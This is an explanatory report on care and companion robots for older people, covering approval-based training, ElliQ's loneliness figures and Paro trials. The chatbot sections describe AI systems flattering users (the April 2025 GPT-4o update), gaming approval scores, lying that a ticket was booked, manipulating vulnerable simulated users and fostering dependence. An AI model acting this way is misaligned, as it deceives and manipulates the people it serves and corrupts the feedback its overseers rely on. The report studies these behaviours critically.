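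How much the robot defers also depends on how far it trusts her answers. Suppose it believes that she gives the wrong answer 30% of the time, because she is confused or doesn't want to be a burden. Asking is then worth

0.7 × 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 0.3 × 6 − 0.5 = 0.92

which is slightly less than phoning without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the same pattern when they studied whether a robot would let a person switch it off. The robot had a reason to allow it as long as it was unsure what the person wanted and thought the person's decision was reasonably sound. For people with dementia this is an uncomfortable result, because a robot that takes them to be unreliable will consult them less. A designer could require the robot to ask anyway before anything important, but that rule would have to come from outside the calculation.

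For years, researchers could solve assistance games only in very small examples, because the robot has to plan for every goal the person might have. In 2025, Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant to help people build houses in Minecraft without telling it the plan, and people finished in fewer actions with its help. Those people were copying a plan, so they knew what the house should look like, but Anna may not have decided whether she wants help with the roses, and asking her may influence her answer.

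The evidence on how much people mind a robot's questions is mixed. Maroto-Gómez and colleagues concluded that frequent questions did not bother students, because those who had to rate every activity spent about as much time with Mini as the others did. But time spent is only indirect evidence, and a student who visits a laboratory for 20 minutes may be more patient than someone who lives with the robot. The type of question also matters, since tapping a number after a song is much less work than the 41 comparisons that wore people out in the kitchen study.

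### How to help and how to live

The preferences in these studies are all quick to judge. Anna can tell after a few minutes' experience whether she likes a song, wants the cup handed to her slowly or prefers the robot to stay a metre away. A wrong guess does little harm, and the robot can try again tomorrow. The people with dementia interviewed for *In-Home Social Robots Design for Cognitive Stimulation Therapy in Dementia Care* (2025) all agreed that a therapy robot should adapt to their preferences. One wanted 20-minute sessions and the others wanted 30 minutes, and some preferred 2 p.m. while another preferred the morning.

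Anna can't decide whether to risk a fall to keep her garden by trying both lives for a week and rating them, because the fall may come in two years or never. A robot could describe the two lives, much like the 16 imaginary lives used in developing ICECAP-O, and ask her to choose. But her answer would depend on how the robot described them, and she might want to discuss it with her daughter first. She also needs to make this decision only a few times, so the robot would have too few choices from which to learn a weight.

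The two kinds of preference are sometimes hard to separate. Suppose Anna tells the robot to stop going on about her tablets. A system like the one for the kitchen robot would probably remind her less often, since the frequency of reminders is one of its settings. She may only dislike the voice or think that twice a day is too often, but she may also have decided to skip her diuretic on gardening mornings. The robot should ask her which it is. If she dislikes the voice, the robot can change it at once, but if she has decided to skip the diuretic, her doctor should talk to her about what that could do to her heart.

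## Chatbots trained on their users' approval

Newer companion robots for old people talk through large language models, the programs behind chatbots. The Pepper robot that discussed photographs with 11 people with dementia ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. These robots take on the tendencies of their language models, which developers train partly on whether people like their replies. There is little evidence so far from care robots about the effects of training for approval, but chatbots have hundreds of millions of users, and the best-documented failure of this kind of training involved GPT-4o.

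### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI trains its chatbot with reinforcement learning, using several reward signals. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), these signals measure whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it.

In an update that reached all ChatGPT users on 25 April 2025, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changed how the model handled memory and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI thinks that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The new version endorsed people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Researchers call this sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user when the situation calls for something else.

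The new version did well on OpenAI's automatic tests. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but nobody had asked them to look for flattery, and no test required for release measured it. OpenAI released the model because the small group of users who tried it had responded well. That trial could hardly have caught the problem, since it judged the model partly by thumbs-up ratings, which the training had just rewarded.

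By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday, 28 April. Afterwards it started adding tests for flattery to its release process and committed to blocking a release over faults such as dishonesty or a bad personality, even when user ratings are good. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to give far more weight to long-term satisfaction.

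This is OpenAI's own early assessment, and it can't show how much of the flattery came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because the company changed several things at once. The maker of Anna's robot could still easily repeat the mistake by rewarding the robot when she says she enjoyed a chat, then testing it by asking whether she likes the robot.

### Choosing harder for approval

Suppose that on an icy morning Anna tells her robot she is going out to prune the roses. Its language model can produce four equally likely replies. A second model predicts how much she will approve of each, on a scale from 1 to 5. The last column shows the true benefit to her, which the robot cannot see.

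| Reply | Approval | Benefit |
|---|---|---|
| "You're too old to be out there." | 1 | −2 |
| "Sorry, I didn't catch that." | 2 | 0 |
| "The path is icy until eleven. Shall I remind you then?" | 4 | 8 |
| "Wonderful! Nobody knows those roses like you do." | 5 | −2 |

A simple way to select replies for approval is best-of-n. The program drafts n replies at random and uses the one with the highest approval score. A larger n selects more strongly for approval, and training a model on the scores has a similar effect.

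| Drafts | Chance that Anna hears the flattery | Average approval | Average benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 44% | 3.9 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 58% | 4.3 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 76% | 4.7 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 94% | 4.9 | −1.4 |

When the robot chooses between two drafts, it can often discard an insulting or useless reply. When it chooses among ten, the drafts almost certainly include a flattering reply, which always gets a higher approval score than the useful one. A developer who looked only at approval scores would think each increase in the number of drafts was an improvement.

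Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the prize. They prove that under certain conditions, which best-of-n meets, the true benefit rises throughout, falls throughout, or changes direction exactly once. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a score that always exceeds the true benefit by the same amount, which does no damage because it still puts the replies in the right order. Anna's robot chooses badly because the error in its score is largest for the reply it ranks first.

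One remedy is to select less strongly for approval. Khalaf and colleagues offer a method for finding the best stopping point, but it needs true scores as well as approval scores, and nobody has true scores for Anna. Another remedy is to keep retraining the model that predicts approval. In simulations, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that this reduced the damage, although the gains began to level off after three rounds. But retraining corrects mistakes about what people approve of, so it won't help if Anna really does like the flattering reply best.

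### Do people reward flattery?

Some bad feedback is noise. Anna taps 2 when she means 4, or marks down a good reply because her hip hurts. These errors go in both directions, so they average out over many ratings. More ratings don't correct a consistent bias, such as Anna giving higher ratings to replies that tell her she is right.

People prefer agreement less strongly than the GPT-4o case suggests. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used an AI grader to compare the replies people chose with those they rejected in three large sets of ratings. The chosen reply was more often the more agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, but ties were the most common result. Much of the preference was also for agreement with true claims, which is fine.

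The exceptions depended on who was rating. When someone made a mistaken claim about morals or relationships, visitors to an open rating site favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points. Raters recruited in five countries for a study of diverse values favoured the less agreeable reply by 2.3 points. A developer can therefore reduce flattery by choosing raters and instructions carefully, but can't choose among raters when a robot learns from Anna alone.

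Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found that giving models a description of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points across 14 models. This is a problem for a care robot, which needs a description of Anna to fit her at all. Replacing her ratings with an AI judge's might not prevent inappropriate agreement. The researchers trained a small model using judges whose instructions stressed values such as empathy and supportiveness, and it agreed inappropriately about 3 points more often than when the instructions played those values down.

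Flattery can also harm people who enjoy it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more than humans did, even when users described deceiving someone. Brief conversations with a flattering model left people surer that they were right and less willing to make up after a quarrel. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes research in which people rated flattering replies as better and were more eager to use the model again. If Anna fell out with her daughter and the robot took Anna's side, she would probably rate it well, but she might miss a visit from her daughter as a result.

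Users can approve of conversations that may harm them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations with Claude that could distort a user's beliefs or in which a user handed over personal decisions. Some of the researchers work at Anthropic, which makes Claude. Severe cases of each type occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But among more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than average.

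Users gave ratings well below average when they had acted on the chatbot's words against their own values, often because they already regretted it. Ratings stayed above average when users had come to believe something false. Each rating covered a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a different reply. The pattern still makes sense, because people can only mark down a harm they notice, and Anna may not remember by evening who encouraged her to go out on the ice.

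### Changing the person who gives the rating

A system can also get better ratings by influencing the person who gives them. The clearest demonstration is *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024), which trained small language models, far weaker than today's, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one experiment, the chatbot played a therapist to users who wanted encouragement for harmful habits such as drug use. When only 2% of users would reward such encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from descriptions of their character, and it encouraged them while behaving properly with everyone else. The trained model scored the same as the original on standard tests for flattery and toxic language.

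While the therapist chatbot exploited a weakness those users already had, another chatbot learned to change what users wanted. When its ticket-booking tool failed, it first learned to claim that the booking had gone through. After the researchers used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot lied less but began to talk users out of the trip, for example by raising doubts about the weather. Someone who no longer wants to travel won't complain about a missing ticket. A robot that couldn't order Anna's taxi to the garden centre could likewise protect its rating by discouraging her from going, for instance by saying she looks tired.

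The simulated users limit what these experiments can prove, because the researchers decided in advance who would reward what. More recently, *CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) tested commercial models, again with a program playing the users, who grew steadily more attached to the chatbot. One was a recently widowed 58-year-old retiree looking for something to do. Six of eight models encouraged the user's attachment and dependence significantly more than in ordinary conversations. The two AI judges reached opposite conclusions on 10 of 24 planned comparisons, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but they agreed on how the models ranked. Models from the same company behaved alike whatever their size, which suggests that training choices matter. The study did not test whether training on approval caused the behavior.

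Developers may select for dependence without meaning to. In *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions*, Li, Nath and colleagues at Meta (2026) trained a program to predict whether a user would return within six hours. They combined its predictions with other steps to forecast which versions of an assistant would raise engagement, and used the forecasts to choose between versions. They did not train the assistant on the predictions, but choosing versions this way still selects for engagement. A person who can't decide anything without her robot is more likely to return within six hours than someone whose problem the robot has solved.

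A robot in the room may have more influence than a chatbot on a screen. *Responsible Personalisation* (Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues, 2026) cites health-care research in which people trusted robots more than tablets and were more willing to follow the robots' instructions. It also cites studies that found no difference in trust between a robot and its on-screen version, or between a robot and a smart speaker.

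If a robot slowly shifts Anna's tastes towards whatever suits its maker, such as films she has to pay for, it will later seem to be serving her wishes. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) calls this "preference laundering". *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes a limit on how far and how fast a system may move someone's preferences. The developer would compare the preferences a person is likely to develop using the system with those she would develop using a reference system, and cap the difference.

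This would improve on holding Anna's SEIQoL-DW weights at their April values. If she would have tired of the garden anyway, the change appears on both sides of the comparison and the robot may respect it. However, the developer can't observe Anna's life with both systems, so they would have to guess what she would have wanted with the reference system. The result would also depend on whether that system reminds her about the garden or never mentions it.

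### Training for well-being instead

Another approach is to change what the feedback measures. In *Position*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026; not the Andersons of the medication robot) want companies to offer at least one optional mode that aims at users' long-term well-being instead of their approval of the next reply. Days or weeks after a conversation, the company would ask users whether they regretted a decision, saw things more clearly or had made progress towards a goal.

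Such answers are few and arrive late, so the paper also suggests signals that are easier to collect. Developers could score single replies for habits that psychologists link to well-being, such as comforting someone without endorsing what they believe. They could also train a model to predict the outcome from part of a conversation.

Users would choose a role for the system. A concierge would do what they ask, a collaborator would think things through with them, and a coach would challenge them. Whenever the system pushed back, it would briefly explain why, citing the user's goals or the evidence, and the user could overrule it or switch roles. As a coach, Anna's robot might tell her that she wants to stay in her house and that a fall on the icy path could force her to leave it.

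Anderson, Kumar and colleagues expect the objection that long-term outcomes are too hard to measure and that collecting data on them invades privacy. They reply that follow-ups can be voluntary and minimal, and that companies already optimise for engagement, which affects people's lives without anyone checking how. They answer the charge of paternalism by saying that users choose the mode, see the reasons and make the final decision. They concede that defaults and labels would still steer people.

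The first reply works only partly for someone like Anna. After three weeks she may not remember which advice she took, and a bad chest infection could affect her life more than anything the robot said. Her daughter could answer for her, but that would introduce all the biases of a stand-in rating. The robot could count her mornings in the garden instead, but it would have to watch her all day, so the monitoring would not be minimal. Even patchy follow-ups would be a useful check on the robot, because a thumbs-up given on the spot can't show whether she later regretted taking the advice.

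Using Anna's later answers as a reward is riskier, because the robot could lower her regret the same way it could raise her SEIQoL-DW index, by persuading her that the garden doesn't matter. If it were rewarded for her answer in three weeks, it would have that long to influence what she says. Williams and colleagues cite arguments that manipulation would be worst in systems trained over long periods. Their own attempts to train over as many as ten steps were too unstable to show whether this is true.

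The answer to paternalism depends on the person being able to compare the roles and remember her choice. If Anna picks the coach in April and has forgotten by October, she will be living with a robot that argues with her for no reason she can see. She can overrule it if she knows how, but eight of the ten people with cognitive impairment who tried Mini needed help just to pause it. The robot would have to accept a plain "stop that" and occasionally remind her that she chose to be challenged.

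Voluntary choice is also a weaker defence for a care robot than for a general chatbot. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues accept approval as a reasonable objective for tasks such as coding and summarising, but much of what a care robot says concerns how someone lives. If Anna's daughter switches on the well-being mode, Anna has not chosen it, and if nobody does, Anna gets the robot that praises her for going out on the ice. The collaborator would probably be the safest default, since it can mention the ice, offer a reminder for eleven and leave the decision to her.

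### Exploiting old age under EU law

Article 5(1)(b) of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities. According to DLA Piper (2025), the ban has three conditions: the person is vulnerable because of age, disability or their social or economic situation; the system has the aim or effect of materially distorting their behaviour; and it causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and the European Commission's guidelines on it are not binding, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur.

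Inside Global Tech's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) lists examples of exploitation from the guidelines, including systems that target older people with deceptive personalised offers and systems that use unpredictable rewards to encourage compulsive use. Persuasion is likely to be lawful if the system is open about what it is doing, allows free and informed consent and complies with other laws.

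A robot that used Anna's confusion to sell her subscriptions could well break the ban. The ban covers effects as well as intent, so the robot might break it even if nobody designed it to exploit her, as when a model learns from ratings which users are easily led. The ban is harder to apply to flattery, because the harm must be significant and flattery usually does a little harm at a time, such as a skipped balance class or a quarrel that lasts an extra month. The user's vulnerability must also come from one of the causes the ban lists. Anna's memory loss would probably qualify, but a younger widow's grief might not.

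Article 5(1)(a) protects people of any age from manipulative or deceptive techniques, but Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that it too covers only techniques that are significantly harmful. A robot that merely agrees with whatever Anna says would usually be legal.

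## ElliQ: a companion judged by loneliness and use

The Israeli company Intuition Robotics makes a talking tabletop robot called ElliQ for old people who live alone. It looks like a small lamp with a head that swivels and lights up, and comes with a touch screen. In May 2022, New York State's Office for the Aging announced it would give more than 800 of them to isolated older residents. Wessling (2023), in *NYSOFA combats aging adult loneliness with ElliQ robot*, reported that the robots had reached more than 800 people and reduced loneliness by 95%. Both figures are misleading. A month later, Fortune (2023) put deliveries at just over 300 of a planned 834. The 95% figure does not measure how much less lonely people felt.

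### How ElliQ starts a conversation

ElliQ starts conversations, whereas most voice assistants wait for a command. *ElliQ, an AI-Driven Social Robot to Alleviate Loneliness* (Broadbent, Loveys and colleagues, 2024) describes how the robot works. Elizabeth Broadbent is a health psychologist at the University of Auckland, and three of her seven co-authors work for ElliQ's maker. A camera and a microphone detect when someone is nearby. The software then chooses something to say or suggest based on the person's habits and interests, the mood of what they say, how they responded to earlier suggestions and the time of day. It might propose a game, a breathing exercise, a video call or a virtual museum tour.

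According to AARP's *How Older Adults Are Using Robots to Reduce Isolation, Bolster Health*, users choose their own health goals, such as exercising more, and can name people for the robot to contact about their progress. Anna could pick her balance exercises as a goal and decide whether the robot updates her daughter. She would have more say than she had with the exercise robot whose reward an engineer wrote.

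It is harder to tell what objective the software uses to pick suggestions. *Recommendations for designing conversational companion robots with older adults through foundation models* points out that the software is proprietary, so outsiders don't know how it learns. Broadbent and colleagues give one clue when they write that the user's trust in the robot can be classified by how often, how consistently, in how many ways and how deeply the person interacts with it. By that standard, Anna's relationship with the robot improves whenever she uses it more.

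After testing ElliQ with about 200 people in 2018 and 2019, the company also adjusted how often the robot speaks up. Some later users were still surprised or annoyed that it prompted them several times a day.

### Where the 95% comes from

The Office for the Aging published the figure on 1 August 2023. According to Broadbent and colleagues, it came from 107 people who had the robot for at least 30 days. Greg Olsen, the agency's acting director, explained to Fortune that 95% of users had *reported a reduction* in loneliness. So about 102 people said they felt less lonely, but the figure doesn't show by how much.

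The question they answered was probably from the CoBot-I-7, a seven-item questionnaire that the company used across its programmes. The University of Auckland's *Could AI-powered 'companion' robots combat loneliness?* (2023) lists Broadbent and two of her co-authors on the ElliQ paper among the questionnaire's developers. For the loneliness item, people report whether they feel less lonely when the robot is with them. They answer after at least a month with the robot, so they have to remember how lonely they were before. Neither the maker nor Broadbent and colleagues describe a comparison group.

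ElliQ's maker, Intuition Robotics, published similar results before and after New York's announcement. For its *2022 ElliQ Impact Report* (2022), 40 users volunteered to answer questions. The company says it used a standard loneliness scale, but it reports only how many people agreed with statements about the robot. Two weeks after the announcement, the company's *The Results Are In* (2023) gave results from a larger survey, which Broadbent and colleagues later analysed in their paper.

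| Published by | People who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Intuition Robotics, November 2022 | 40 volunteers | Nobody disagreed that ElliQ made them feel less alone |
| Office for the Aging, August 2023 | 107 | 95% less lonely |
| Intuition Robotics, August 2023 | 173 of 278 | 95.9% less lonely |
| Broadbent and colleagues, March 2024 | The same 173 of 278 | 80% agreed or strongly agreed that they felt less lonely |

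Neither publication explains why the same survey produced both 95.9% and 80%. The company may have counted milder answers. On quality of life, counting people who said "somewhat better" raises the share who reported an improvement from 74% to 90%.

Even the 80% is probably too high for users in general. People who answered had used the robot on more days than people who didn't, and the figure leaves out anyone who gave up in the first month. If none of the 105 people who didn't answer felt less lonely, the true share would be about half. The robot also asked the questions itself, and Anna, who sits through quizzes to be polite, would be unlikely to tell it that it was no company.

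Demaitre (2024), in *CoBot-I-7 scale study finds that Intuition Robotics’ ElliQ provides companionship*, says the study had randomized controls, but the paper has none. In the same article, Broadbent says that the company mainly ran the study and that a randomized trial should come next.

### Less lonely without more company

Researchers usually measure loneliness with the UCLA Loneliness Scale. Its full version has 20 questions about how often a person has certain feelings. Each answer is scored from 1 to 4, so totals run from 20 to 80, and a higher total means more loneliness. A county office that screens people for ElliQ asks similar questions, such as "How often do you feel that no one really knows you well?"

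The lowest possible score on this scale is 20, so a 95% reduction is impossible for most people. Participants in a Japanese trial started at about 41 on average, and a 95% reduction would take them to about 2.

The questions concern feelings because loneliness is the distress of having less or worse company than one wants, while social isolation means seeing few people. Suppose Anna's only visitor is her daughter, who comes every Sunday. After a month with a robot that remembers the names of her roses, Anna answers "rarely" instead of "sometimes" on four questions, and her score falls by 4 points. She may count the robot as someone who knows her, she may enjoy Sundays more because she has stories to tell, or she may have stopped hoping for other visitors. In all three cases, her daughter's visits are still her only human company.

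A fall of this kind still has some value, because loneliness is painful. But if Anna has merely stopped hoping, her score has improved just as her rating of the garden did when she got used to six pots on a windowsill.

### Trials with a comparison group

The most informative trial, reported in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness* (Murayama and Takase, 2025), tested a different robot, a small talking one called BOCCO emo. The trial enrolled 73 lonely people aged 65 and over who lived alone in and around Tokyo, and 36 of them, chosen at random, received the robot for four weeks. Two people in the robot group and three in the control group dropped out. The 68 who remained had an average age of 82, and all but four were women.

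Loneliness fell by 3.7 points in the robot group and 0.6 in the control group. The difference of 3.1 points (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 5.9) is a modest effect of about 0.3 standard deviations. When planning the trial, the researchers assumed a difference of 7 points would be meaningful. General well-being also improved, but depression did not change significantly.

The number of contacts with friends, neighbours and relatives stayed at about 37 a month in both groups. That estimate is too imprecise to rule out a loss or gain of seven or eight contacts a month.

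However, human operators wrote BOCCO emo's replies, day and night, and relatives could send messages through it. The participants therefore got more human attention, which the questions about contacts did not cover. Murayama and Takase expect the result to carry over to automatic robots because users of those robots describe similar experiences. That may be right, but some participants said that BOCCO emo felt like talking to a person, and people were in fact writing its replies. The control group also knew they had received nothing, and the trial excluded people with cognitive impairment.

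Results for other robots are mixed. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes a two-month study of 60 older people living alone, half of whom had an AI care robot. Loneliness, isolation and depression improved in the robot group relative to the control group. Changes among users of another robot, Hyodol, were not statistically significant.

The women in *A five−case series of 18−month home use of a conversational companion robot* resemble Anna more closely. They were 85 to 90 years old, lived at home and had mild cognitive impairment or late-onset psychosis. After 18 months with a talking robot, they said they enjoyed the conversations, and four of the five wanted to keep it, but their scores on psychological scales did not consistently improve. Five people are too few to settle anything, though these cases suggest that someone can enjoy a companion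 robot for that long without scoring better on such scales.

AARP also cites an eight-week MIT Media Lab study in which robots supposedly improved the well-being of 70 older Americans. This is very probably the study reported in *A Robotic Companion for Psychological Well-Being* (Jeong, Aymerich-Franch and colleagues, 2023), which had 70 participants but does not describe them as old. *Designing and Deploying Robotic Companions to Improve Human Psychological Wellbeing* (Jeong, 2022) appears to report on the same deployment, in 80 homes during the COVID-19 pandemic. It examines how age affected the results, so the participants' ages must have varied. Dropout may explain the difference between 80 homes and 70 participants.

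The MIT researchers compared three robots. One was a plain assistant, one taught positive psychology exercises like a coach, and one offered the same exercises like a friend. The friendly robot improved people's well-being and their bond with the robot the most. The comparison can show that a robot's manner matters, but not that having a robot is better than having none, because every participant had one.

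*A Randomized Controlled Trial of Robotic Support for Enhanced Later Life (RoSELL)* (2025), a registered trial in long-term care, compares a robot that moves around and starts interactions, the same robot responding only to touch, and no robot. A similar trial of ElliQ could show whether it helps people when it speaks first or only makes them use it more.

### Thirty interactions a day

The second well-known figure comes from usage data on the New York robots, also published on 1 August 2023. Wessling reports that "some users" interacted with the robot more than 30 times a day, six days a week. Olsen told Fortune the average was 33.6 times a day, and WAMC's *New York matches AI robots to isolated seniors* gives 37. None of the three accounts includes a comparison with similar people who had another device.

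The number of interactions depends heavily on what counts as one, which neither Wessling nor WAMC defines. If the robot greets Anna when she comes into the kitchen and she says good morning, that could count as an interaction. In the Tokyo trial, where an exchange meant one message and one reply, people averaged 5.5 exchanges a day. Intuition Robotics could also raise the count by making ElliQ speak more often.

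The company nevertheless treats use as a sign of benefit. Intuition Robotics' *The Impact Of The State-Funded Program On Older New Yorkers* (2024) first cites the 30 interactions a day when explaining what the 95% reduction in loneliness means.

Suppose Anna's robot logs 34 interactions a day. To find out why, someone could take the robot away for two weeks, with her agreement, or arrange a weekly lift to a garden club. Her reactions would probably differ as follows.

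| Why she uses it so much | Without the robot | With a lift to the garden club |
|---|---|---|
| It does her good | She is lonelier | She goes, and tells the robot about it afterwards |
| Habit | She misses it for a day or two | She goes, and uses the robot as before when she is home |
| She has nobody else | She is lonelier | She goes, and uses the robot much less |
| She has come to prefer it to people | She is lonelier at first, then rings her friends | She stays at home with the robot |

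The log alone isn't enough to distinguish these cases. A robot rewarded for use would be rewarded in any of them, and would have an incentive to discourage attendance at the garden club.

Research on chatbots also suggests that heavy use can mean different things. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 American users of Character.AI, where people chat with invented characters. More intensive use was associated with higher well-being overall, but people who used the chatbots mainly for companionship had lower well-being. People with fewer friends and relatives were also more likely to seek companionship there, so some of them may have been unhappy before they started.

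### Does a companion crowd out people?

*Living with AI Companions*, a September 2026 follow-up by Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about a year later, a dropout of 63%. People who used the chatbots intensively at the start tended to do so a year later. Heavy users at the second survey spent less time with other people in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being.

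The effects are small. An increase of one standard deviation in intensity went with 0.17 standard deviations less time with people, and each standard deviation of time with people went with about 0.14 of well-being. Multiplying the two gives the estimated effect through lost company:

−0.17 × 0.14 ≈ −0.02

The study can't show that chatbots caused the loss. The researchers measured time with other people only in the second survey, so they don't know whether it had fallen. Someone who lost a partner between the surveys might have seen fewer people, felt worse and turned to a chatbot for comfort, which would produce the same pattern. The researchers adjusted for earlier well-being and for who dropped out, but neither adjustment rules this out.

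Anna's situation is also very different from that of the Character.AI users surveyed. At the second survey, their median age was 26 and the oldest was 66. A 26-year-old who spends the evening with a chatbot could often have gone out instead. If Anna were housebound, most of her hours with the robot would replace television or silence. ElliQ also suggests calls to family, and 56% of the people in Broadbent's survey agreed that it helped them connect with others.

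ElliQ can draw people who rarely get out away from the little company they have. WAMC describes Martha Lipham, who uses a wheelchair and lives in a senior housing complex in Elmira, New York. She likes the bingo night there but prefers ElliQ to the other players, and one Thursday she skipped bingo to talk to the robot. Judged by usage data, that evening would count in the robot's favour.

How much company a housebound person has also depends on whether others visit. If Anna's daughter hears that the robot has cured her mother's loneliness, she may feel less need to drive over on Sundays. A survey limited to users' own habits would not reveal why any visits stopped.

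### The case for giving people the robot

The agency and ElliQ's maker, Intuition Robotics, have a serious case for using the robot. Volunteers and care workers are scarce, and Intuition Robotics points out that most ways of relieving loneliness take a lot of human effort. WAMC reports that New York's programme costs $1.4 million over two years, or about $1,700 for each planned robot. Olsen compares this with the nearly $7 billion that social isolation costs Medicare, the federal health insurance for older Americans. According to the University of Melbourne, the agency regards ElliQ as an addition to human relationships, not a replacement.

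Dor Skuler, who runs Intuition Robotics, told WAMC that he would rather place fewer robots than put them in the wrong homes. If a user says "I love you", ElliQ might reply that this makes its processor overheat, to remind the user that it is a machine. Skuler also told AARP about a woman who kept saying she felt unwell. With her permission, ElliQ alerted her contact, and doctors treated her for sepsis.

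These are good reasons to try the robot, especially for someone who would otherwise talk to nobody all day. The savings are more doubtful because Olsen's figures are about isolation, while New York's headline result is about loneliness, which can fall even if a person sees nobody new. The screening questions are meant to find very lonely people, but Allison Marziliano, who studies loneliness at the Feinstein Institutes for Medical Research, warned in WAMC's report that such people tend to want less contact with others, so a robot could make their social lives worse.

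In September 2023 the agency still had more than 500 robots to hand out, so it could have checked this cheaply. It could have drawn lots for who got one first and asked everyone, before and after, the 20 loneliness questions and how often they saw other people. Murayama and Takase did much the same in Tokyo, and offered the control group the robot after the trial.

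## Paro: contentment set against welfare

New York asked ElliQ's users whether they felt less lonely. Many people with advanced dementia cannot answer such a question reliably, so researchers who test robots with them mostly observe their behaviour. The robot they have studied most is Paro, a furry machine modelled on a baby harp seal. It weighs 2.55 kg and responds to stroking or speech by moving its flippers, blinking and making seal noises. *A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement on Older Adults* (Inoue, Kono and colleagues, 2026) describes how it learns the name its user gives it and becomes more affectionate with use. Paro cannot hold a conversation or remind anyone to take a pill. It offers little besides comfort and amusement, which makes it a good case for asking how much contentment is worth.

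### What Paro added to a soft toy

*Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool* (Moyle, Jones and colleagues, 2017) reports a trial of 415 people with dementia in 28 Australian care homes, in which the homes were randomly assigned to three groups. In nine homes, each participant received Paro for 15 minutes three times a week for ten weeks. In ten others, participants received the same seal switched off, and in the remaining nine they had their usual care. A research assistant handed over the seal with a fixed script and then left, so any benefit had to come from the seal, not a helper.

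The researchers filmed everyone before and during sessions and measured how long each person looked at the seal, talked to it, showed pleasure or seemed agitated. The table gives the significant differences, expressed in standard deviations, and a dash means there was no significant difference.

| | Week 1 | Week 5 | Week 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking at the seal: Paro against switched-off seal | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.68 |
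| Pleasure: Paro against switched-off seal | 0.59 | – | – |
| Pleasure: Paro against usual care | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Less agitation: Paro against usual care | 0.24 | – | 0.31 |

The electronics mainly made people pay more attention to the seal. They looked at the working seal much more than at the switched-off one, and by week 10 they also talked to it somewhat more. But after the first week they did not show significantly more pleasure with it, and they were never significantly calmer. If a robot were rewarded for holding someone's gaze, the working seal would score clearly higher, even though the people holding it may have felt no better. Five weeks after the sessions ended, no benefit remained.

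The trial's headline effects against usual care are smaller, at 0.20 for pleasure and 0.12 for agitation. They appear to average the difference at week 10 with the difference before anyone had a seal, which was close to zero. The same averaging makes the switched-off seal look more effective than it was. Its one significant advantage over usual care was that people spent less time showing no emotion, but a difference of the same size already existed at the start. Moyle and colleagues suggest that a soft toy may be adequate when money is short. That may be right, since the switched-off seal's results for pleasure and agitation at week 10 fell between those for Paro and usual care, but the trial was not precise enough to distinguish it from either.

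Paro also seems to have upset a few people. In the first weeks, participants with Paro showed more anger than those without a seal. In the videos, some were busy when it arrived, some minded other residents handling it, and some were angry when the assistant took it away, but they were not angry at the seal itself. Staff ratings of each person's agitation over the previous two weeks showed no difference between the groups, although many staff left the forms blank or unfinished.

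### Better moods without a better quality of life

Moyle and colleagues did not measure quality of life, but some of the 11 trials of social robots reviewed in *The Effectiveness of Social Robots for Older Adults* (Pu and colleagues, 2019) did. The combined results of those trials showed no significant effect on quality of life, and later reviews agree. *Intelligent Robot Interventions for People With Dementia* (Fan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) found that robots reduced agitation and anxiety, but put the effect on quality of life at only 0.05 standard deviations. *Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies* (Kim and Jeon, 2026) estimates it at 0.15, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.41 to 0.71, and rates the certainty of the evidence as very low.

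The contrast between mood and quality of life is clearest in a review by Ong and colleagues, which *From Social Robotics to Ecological Cognitive Care* summarises. Robots improved positive mood by 0.43 standard deviations and quality of life by 0.09. Some of this gap may be noise, because the interval for quality of life (−0.28 to 0.46) includes an effect as large as the one on mood. Results also vary between trials. Kim and Jeon describe one trial in which Paro improved quality of life only for people with severe dementia, and another in which a day-care group with Paro did worse than the control group. *Increasing efficiency and well-being* reports three studies in which quality of life held steady or improved over seven to ten weeks with Paro.

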